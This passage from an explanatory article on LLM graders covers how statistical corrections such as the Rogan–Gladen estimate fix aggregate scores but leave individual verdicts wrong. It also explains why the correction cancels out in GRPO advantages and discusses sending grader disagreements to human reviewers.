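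Like the Rogan–Gladen estimate, the regression assumes that a grader's TPR and TNR don't depend on whose work it is judging. Jain and colleagues call this a strong assumption. It was plainly false for some graders of trivia answers, such as Llama-2 70B, which treated the mistakes of two related models quite differently. The method also takes a lot of work to set up, because every grader must judge every model's comments and people must label all the comments from at least one model.

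### Single verdicts stay wrong

Both corrections fix the average but leave the individual verdicts unchanged. When the example grader accepts 855 of 1,000 answers, the correction implies that about 375 of the acceptances are false, without identifying which ones. Each accepted answer has the same 56% chance of being correct, and each rejected answer has the same 14% chance. A benchmark may need only the total, but a student receiving feedback or a filter choosing training examples depends on the individual verdict.

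Scores for single responses are little better. The Rogan–Gladen formula turns a single yes into about 1.19 points and a single no into about −3.57. These values average out correctly over many verdicts, but for a response that meets six of ten criteria, the corrected total would typically miss the true score of 6 by nearly 5 points, if errors on different criteria are independent.

The correction has no effect in GRPO training because it multiplies every reward by the same number and adds a constant, and both cancel when GRPO calculates the advantages. The bad responses that the grader accepted still receive the same advantage as the good ones.

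Correcting an individual verdict requires new information about the case, from a better grader or a person. Jain and colleagues suggest sending people the items on which graders disagree. This settles doubtful cases efficiently, but it would not reveal the quarter or more of invalid comments that all 14 graders accepted. Every grader also accepted some 3,200 valid comments, so a person checking the unanimous acceptances would have to read about 25 to 28 of them to find one invalid comment.
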